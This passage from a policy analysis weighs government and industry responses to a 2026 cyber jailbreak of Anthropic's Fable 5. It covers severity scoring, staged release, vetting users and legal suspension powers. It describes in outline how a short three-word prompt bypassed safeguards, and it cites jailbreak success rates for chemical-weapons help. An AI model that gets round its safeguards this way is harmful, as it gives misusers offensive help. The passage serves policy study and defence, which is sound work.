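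The best argument for restricting access as well as fixing the jailbreak is that a restriction on users applies whatever technique they use, including techniques nobody has reported. But the restriction has to be permanent to give that protection, and the provider can get some of the same protection by monitoring accounts for abuse, which works against misusers of any nationality.

Providers may also be able to act as quickly as the rule by making a rough, temporary repair. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It could widen the safety margin for a whole type of request on day 20 and narrow it again on day 70. If the wider margin stopped 80% of misuse (another invented figure), it would prevent 16 units before the full repair and about 28 in total. Programmers would get many false alarms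 for those 50 days, but they could still use the model for other types of request. Anthropic hasn't shown publicly how quickly it can do this.

### Grading a jailbreak

Whether any of these measures is justified depends on how dangerous the jailbreak is, and in June the government and Anthropic had not agreed on how to judge that. Anthropic then proposed a method, which it has been drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The method is partly based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

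The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four criteria and add up the scores. The last column applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, though only the first entry follows directly from Anthropic's published tests.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
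|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Probably middling, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Probably middling, since a short prompt worked but the scripts took manual steps |
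| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | High, since the prompt is three ordinary words |

Amazon's finding is a CJS-0, because any finding that scores zero for capability gain gets that grade, whatever its other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another CJS-0 from Anthropic's appendix, a textbook example of a database attack. A publicly shared prompt that switched off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be a CJS-4, at the other end of the scale.

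The rating of Amazon's finding depends heavily on the zero for capability gain. If an assessor gave the finding 1 for capability gain, 2 each for breadth and ease, and 4 for discoverability, the total would be 9. Assuming every criterion goes up to 4, as capability gain does, that is more than half the maximum of 16. A small disagreement about what other models can do could therefore move the finding from the bottom of the scale to near the middle.

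The zero also applies only to the simple flaws that Amazon tested, and the same prompt might have scored much higher on a hard target. The draft partly allows for surprises by letting assessors raise a grade above the calculated one, but never lower it. They could raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

Capability gain is roughly the opposite of *s*, since it is low when people can get the same help elsewhere. None of the four criteria depends on the user's nationality, so a high grade is a reason to act quickly but not to act only against foreign users.

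Resilient Cyber thinks Anthropic's criteria are a solid foundation but expects them to have some of the same problems as CVSS. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or how exposed a particular system was. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, and Anthropic's criteria don't account for this difference. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It would prefer the work to be merged with a project such as OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, of which its writer is a founding member.

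In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Five months after the order, the industry had moved from one company's draft to a joint proposal. Industry ownership remains a problem, because an official who wanted to justify the next order could still choose a different standard.

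### Vetting users and releasing models in stages

Trusted access also restricts who can use a model, but the provider selects people by their work and organisation. It works well alongside a strict fix for the jailbreak. If Anthropic could vet a hospital's security team, it could give that team a looser classifier and keep the strict one for everyone else. This would answer part of Moussouris's complaint, but only if vetting reached far beyond the roughly 50 organisations that had Mythos 5. Trusted access also makes each approved account more valuable to steal.

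In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first and opens the model to the public later. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It began on 26 June with a limited preview for a few trusted partners and told the government who was taking part. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later.

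A preview like this might have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon was one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, so its researchers could have found the jailbreak during the preview, and Anthropic could have worked on the repair before the public launch. Twelve days wouldn't have been long enough at the pace of the June repair, so Anthropic would have had to extend the preview. The delay would have annoyed waiting customers, but much less than losing a model they had started to use. However, a small group won't find every jailbreak, and the public launch still exposes the model to many more people, who may try other methods.

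Testing before release has the same limit. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, yet three ordinary words bypassed them. The testers may have missed the trick, or found something similar and considered it harmless. More testing would help most with serious jailbreaks, since expert testers concentrate on those.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for this kind of testing. According to Lawfare, the framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, expressly avoids creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law.

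After the dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with its technical staff available during the tests. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to let them test the fixes. This last promise is especially useful, because officials who had tested a fix themselves would depend less on the company's figures.

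*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish the finished framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework includes a standard for jailbreaks or what happens when a released model fails to meet it.

### Narrower controls and wider standards

A government can bar particular foreigners from using a model instead of barring all of them. Suppose it lists a few countries that account for 50 of the 70 units of foreign harm in the example. This rule would be easier to evade than a rule against all foreigners, because a misuser could pose as a Canadian as well as an American, so assume that people who evade it cause 60% of the harm. Starting on day 20, the rule would prevent 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 80 = 6.4 units, compared with about 11 for a rule against all foreigners. The great majority of honest foreign customers would keep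 their access.

Anthropic's location rules already bar users in the most likely countries, so much of even this benefit would exist without a new rule. The government could contribute more by naming specific companies, because its intelligence agencies sometimes know things about a customer that the provider can't find out. In the dispute over a telecoms firm on the Glasswing list, a request about one customer seems to have been enough, and nobody else lost access.

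Other measures would extend safeguards to more models instead of restricting who has access. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also announced a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already use. Misusers can get around every measure in the table by switching to a model with worse protection, and a common standard would address this weakness. If the standard cut *s* from 0.6 to 0.4, the repair in the example would prevent about 18 units instead of 12. The standard wouldn't affect open-weight models that people run themselves.

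Such a standard could still improve safeguards considerably. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success within about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon. These results concern chemistry rather than hacking, but they show that leading developers' safeguards still differ a good deal.

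In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The public cannot jailbreak these models during the pause, which applies equally to Americans and foreigners. But the pause does not affect models already on sale, and misusers can turn to other developers. It also depends on Anthropic's willingness to lose sales, which may not last if competitors keep releasing models.

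### Whether the order worked as leverage

A defender of the June order could argue that its main benefit was the heavy pressure it put on Anthropic to fix the flaw, rather than the barring of foreigners. The company fixed the flaw in less than three weeks.

The calculation suggests that pressure to fix the jailbreak sooner could reduce misuse more than the restriction itself. If a nationality rule takes effect on day 20 and the pressure moves the fix from day 70 to day 40, the total reduction in misuse rises from about 19 units to 27. The earlier fix adds 7.7 units, slightly more than the 7 from barring foreigners until day 70. However, the order could also delay the fix by keeping foreign staff and testers off the model.

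There is good evidence that the pressure changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company considered the jailbreak minor and within its safety margin, so without the pressure it might not have built a special classifier for it, and would certainly have had less reason to hurry. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that the suspension also gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show it had a credible way to receive jailbreak reports. The programme it opened on HackerOne is unusually transparent because anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. It pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

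Not all of this came from the order. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the launch, and it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. If the jailbreak was minor, a faster repair prevented very little harm and added false alarms for everyone. The leverage argument is strongest for a serious jailbreak, but a developer would already have good reasons to fix that quickly.

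The order's critics can reply that a request would have been enough. The request on 12 June failed, but it set a 90-minute deadline and reportedly lacked detail, so it was a poor test of whether a reasoned request would work. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. WIRED reports that the White House has also asked both companies to delay recent releases.

It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic's example. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI certainly took note, and that the June order is an implicit threat behind every later request. If so, OpenAI's cooperation is partly evidence for the leverage argument, and the government now has many of the powers of a licensing authority without published standards or an obvious way to appeal. Conner worries that an administration could use these powers to favour one company over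 another.

This kind of leverage may also discourage people, such as an AI company's investors and customers, from reporting jailbreaks to the government. After Amazon raised a flaw, a company in which it had invested billions lost its newest product for 18 days.

A statute could provide the same pressure with fewer of these problems. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. Such a law could let the government suspend a model for everyone, without having to present a safety measure as an export control. In the example, suspending the model for everyone prevents 32 units instead of 19.

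A requirement to fix the jailbreak would still put pressure on providers as identity checks improve. In June, the order put so much pressure on Anthropic because the company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans and had to switch the model off. A provider that could check nationality would have kept its American customers and much of its income, so it would have had less reason to fix the jailbreak quickly, even though the jailbreak would still have worked for those customers.

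Officials had no such statute to use in June because Congress hadn't passed one. WIRED notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety reports, and that Illinois will soon require outside audits, but that no specific federal safety requirements exist yet. Officials believed the jailbreak was dangerous, and the company wouldn't withdraw the model, so they had a better case for using export law than they would have had if Congress had given them a proper suspension power.
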